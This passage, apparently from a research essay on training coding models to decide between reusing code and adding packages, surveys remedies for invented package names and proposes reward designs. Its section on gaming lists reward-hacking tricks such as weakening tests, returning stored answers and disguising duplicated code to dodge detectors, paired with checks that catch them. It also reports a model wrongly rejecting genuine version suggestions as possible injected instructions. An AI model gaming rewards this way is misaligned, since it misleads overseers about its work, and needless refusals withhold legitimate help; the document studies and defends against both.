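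Training on tests can still indirectly affect whether a model reuses existing code or writes its own. If agents often fail because they misread existing functions, training will favour writing new code. It will favour reuse if existing functions help them avoid mistakes. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### Early remedies for invented packages

The first attempts to train better package choices dealt with a narrower problem, the names that models invent. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two small open models:

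- **Retrieval.** They had a model write short descriptions of what the 20,000 most popular Python packages could do, and added the five most relevant descriptions to each prompt.
- **Self-checking.** They asked the model whether each package it had named was real. If it said no, it had to answer again without that package, up to five times.
- **Fine-tuning.** They removed the invented names from the answers in their main experiment and trained the models further on the remaining 560,000.

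| Share of package names that were invented | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. One possible reason is that the training answers were lists of packages, so the models got no practice writing code.

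Later tests of retrieval and self-checking on small models were less encouraging. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that retrieval reduced invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. It also scored whether the suggested packages suited the task, since a model can avoid inventing names by suggesting nothing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) tested three models on Rust packages. Self-checking lowered the rate of invented names by two to three percentage points from about 20%. Retrieval lowered it by at most two points and slightly raised it for one model.

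*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use training. While a model writes an install command, the program blocks any text that can't lead to a name on a list of real packages. This eliminated invented names in install commands for all five models tested, added at most 0.3 seconds to each response and didn't harm the models' coding. But the model must still finish the command with a name on the list, which may be the wrong package or one that an attacker has registered.

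### Training for concise, current and secure code

*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) is the closest study to training for reuse. Kadam trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to use 12 little-known Python libraries, with a separate training run for each. The main reward depended on how far a program got, from failing to parse up to passing automatically generated tests. Small bonuses went to programs that made few library calls, avoided redundant code and didn't rewrite functions the library already had.

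The trained model solved 61.4% of the tasks on its first try, compared with 52.7% for ordinary GRPO without the bonuses, and its programs were 27% shorter. But most of the gain probably came from another part of the training, in which Kadam taught the model to treat common sequences of library calls as single steps. A version trained with the bonuses and a gradual increase in difficulty, but without those steps, solved 55.4% and wrote programs only 6% shorter than ordinary GRPO's. He didn't test the bonuses alone. The programs were very short, at about 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and every task called for the given library, so the model never had to decide whether to use one.

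*ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use information about library updates. Each of about 2,000 training examples contained an update note and some old code, and the model had to rewrite the code for the new version. The reward depended on how closely the result matched a correct rewrite. The test used different tasks and made-up library updates, so a model couldn't rely on memory.

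With the update note in its prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 67.3% of the test tasks before reinforcement learning and 78.7% afterwards. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised its score to only 69.4%. Reinforcement learning lowered the model's general coding score by 2.4 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by more than 11. A graded reward worked much better than one that required an exact match, possibly because all the attempts in a group often missed the exact answer and so earned the same reward.

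In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one model to detect security flaws and used its output to reward a code-writing model. They used 24,000 coding tasks that tend to lead to insecure code. A combined score for security and correctness rose by about 10%, while earlier methods had lowered it by 14% to 54%.

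An empty program has no security flaws, so the researchers also penalised answers whose length differed greatly from the original model's answer. In training for reuse, this rule would discourage the behaviour being taught. If a model replaced its own 40-line parser with a ten-line call to a library, the program would shrink by 75% and receive the largest length penalty.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali, 2026) shows why a security score should be paired with tests of whether the code works. In a small trial, an automatic scanner found no security problems in any of the trained model's programs, but only 5% of the programs passed at least one test.

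None of these studies trains a model to choose between reusing code and writing its own, and no published study appears to do so.

### A possible reward

A reward for this choice could start with the tests and subtract penalties for bad decisions:

reward = T × (1 − 0.3D − 0.2N − 0.3V)

T is 1 if the patch passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the patch duplicates existing logic, N is 1 if it adds a needless package, and V is 1 if it chooses a version with a known flaw. Otherwise each is 0. The weights are illustrative. The four date-reading attempts would now score differently:

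| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `parse_timestamp` and passes | 1.0 | +1.24 |
| Writes a second copy of it and passes | 0.7 | +0.41 |
| Adds a needless package, in a version with a known flaw, and passes | 0.5 | −0.14 |
| Fails a test | 0 | −1.51 |

The penalties add up to at most 0.8, so a passing patch always scores higher than a failing one. If they could exceed 1, the model would score higher by giving up. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a coding model in which the task score also has the highest weight.

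The second copy still has a positive advantage because the failed attempt lowers the average. If the group contained only the three passing attempts, the copy's advantage would be −0.16. The penalty for duplication therefore has more effect once the model usually passes. It has no effect if every attempt duplicates the function, because they all earn 0.7 and every advantage is zero. A model that never reuses code would first need examples of reuse.

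Developers could borrow the measures for N and V from DepDec-Bench, but someone would still have to decide which additions are needless in each training task. Like DepDec-Bench's penalties, these three penalties don't penalize an agent for writing its own cryptography. The hidden tests therefore need to include attacks, such as forged signatures, and tasks that call for an established library need a penalty for not using one.

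### How a model could game each term

Training increases whatever earns the reward, including tricks that satisfy the scoring program without improving the code.

| Term | Possible trick | Evidence that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Weaken the tests, or return stored answers for known inputs | Run untouched tests in a clean copy, with new inputs |
| Duplicated logic | Disguise the copy, or call the existing function and ignore its result | Run old and new functions on the same inputs, and check whether breaking the old one changes the output |
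| Needless additions | Copy a package's source into the repository | Compare new files with published packages |
| Known-vulnerable versions | Leave the version out of the manifest, or choose an obscure package nobody has examined | Install the project and check every version it receives, and require evidence that people maintain the package |

A model could easily evade the 80% rule that Ma and colleagues used to detect rewritten functions. If the original function calls five others, a copy that calls only three of them and replaces the other two with its own code scores 60% and is not detected. The rule works well for measuring agents that have no reason to evade it, but using it as a training reward could teach a model to write copies that are harder to find.

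A more reliable test would run both functions on a thousand generated inputs. If they return the same results every time, they probably do the same job, even if their code looks different. A reviewer would still have to rule out coincidences, such as two unrelated checks that both accept ten-digit numbers.

A model could also import a package and barely use it. For example, it might use a cryptography library to load the key for a webhook's signature but write its own code to check the signature. The scoring program can catch this by breaking the library on purpose, as in the `isoparse` test. If it makes the library reject every signature and the agent's code still accepts genuine messages, the library isn't doing the check.

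To identify needless packages, a scoring program could apply a principle from *TRIM* (2026) and judge code in a patch by whether the repair needs it. The program could delete a package's import and the lines that use it, then rerun the tests. If they all still pass, the package probably added nothing, although the tests may not cover what it does.

These extra runs add little time for short programs but a lot for repositories whose tests take several minutes, so trainers could run them on a random sample of attempts. They should also keep at least one check out of the reward. If the reward keeps rising while results on that check get worse, the model is probably learning to exploit flaws in the reward.

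Kadam measured how often programs that ran and returned the right type of value still gave a different output from a reference solution. This happened in 18.2% of such programs with ordinary GRPO and 8.1% with his method, so his higher scores don't seem to come from gaming the tests.

### Expert preferences and written reasons

Tests can't show whether a project will soon need more features from a package, or whether the project's maintainers want to depend on one at all. For these choices, trainers could show experienced developers two patches that pass the tests and ask which they would merge. A second model, called a reward model, would learn to predict their answers and then score new patches.

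*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes a precedent in code review, a tool called CodeMentor whose reward model learned from people's ratings of the tool's suggestions.

A reward model usually gives each patch a score and relates the scores to people's choices like this:

chance that a developer prefers patch A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 90% of developers prefer A, the scores should differ by about 2.2, and if only 60% do, by about 0.4. Disputed choices therefore affect training less than clear ones, as they should, whereas an automatic penalty has the same weight whether or not experts would agree with it.

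Training on reviewers' preferences also has weaknesses. Reviewers judge what they can see, so they may miss a known flaw in a transitive dependency that a scanner would find in seconds. They may also prefer tidy code and confident explanations, which the model would then learn to produce. Expert time is also expensive, while a scoring program can judge thousands of attempts overnight.

A bare preference also doesn't show why one patch was better. If a developer prefers a patch because it uses dateutil, which the project already had, the model may learn only that dateutil is good. A written reason, such as "dateutil is already installed, so this adds nothing to maintain", identifies the deciding fact. Trainers can then use a matched pair of tasks to check whether the model's choice depends on that fact.

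If trainers reward the model's written reasons, it may learn to justify choices it made for other reasons. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning only when the resulting code is correct. For dependency choices, trainers could set a stricter condition by also requiring the model's choice to change when the fact it cites as its reason changes.

Training would probably work best if it used execution results to judge whatever a program can check and expert preferences to choose between patches that pass those checks.

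### Why a fixed bias would fail

Ding and Stevens cite evidence against both always preferring packages and always avoiding them, although either rule would be much simpler to train. In one study, more than 70% of the code in an average Python project's dependencies never ran, so a model that always preferred packages would add a lot of unused code.

Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python libraries from specifications. The agents passed about 80% of the tests for simple libraries, less than 20% for medium ones, and almost none for networking and cryptography libraries. These results date from 2025, and stronger models would surely do better. Still, the gap suggests that a model shouldn't treat simple and difficult libraries alike when deciding whether to reuse a library or write its own code.

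A fixed bias can also enter through the reward by accident. Suppose a patch scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the scoring program subtracts 0.2 for every new package, including necessary ones. A patch that adds one suitable library always passes and scores 0.8. Hand-written code passes 85% of the time and scores 0.85 on average. Training would push the model towards writing its own code, even though that code fails more often. The penalty has to depend on whether the task justifies the package, and the training tasks need to include plenty that justify one and plenty that don't.

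### Looking up package facts

A model can learn to search a repository before writing code, or to assess how much harm a fault would do, and these habits stay useful for years. Package names, versions, flaws and maintainers change every day, so some of the details a model memorises about them will be out of date before anyone uses it.

Wang and colleagues found that giving models suitable dependency versions greatly reduced both known flaws and compatibility problems, while telling them to choose safe versions brought no meaningful improvement. The versions that models chose on their own often didn't work with the code they wrote. Depending on the model, only 19.7% to 63.2% of the code samples passed a check that the versions would install and match how the code used them.

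An agent also has to accept what it looks up. When the tool built by Sharma and colleagues suggested current releases, DeepSeek treated the suggestion as a possible malicious instruction in 9 of 30 runs with GitHub Actions. In one run it rejected a real version 7 as nonexistent because the release was newer than its training data. Claude Opus 5.5 did not treat the suggestions as suspicious. Its harness labelled the message as coming from a hook, a check the user had installed, and instructed the model to treat such messages as the user's own.

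DeepSeek's caution was partly reasonable, since attackers hide instructions in text that agents read. It settled some cases by checking the suggestions against GitHub's official records, and training could reward that habit. Some sources that look official are out of date. In two runs, DeepSeek searched a Java package index that still listed old releases as the newest.

Training can require a model to look up facts by changing them between attempts. In one copy of a task, the registry's advisories could list a flaw in version 2.0 of an invented package, and in another copy, in version 2.1. Always picking the same version would be wrong in one copy, so the model has to check the advisories to choose reliably in both.
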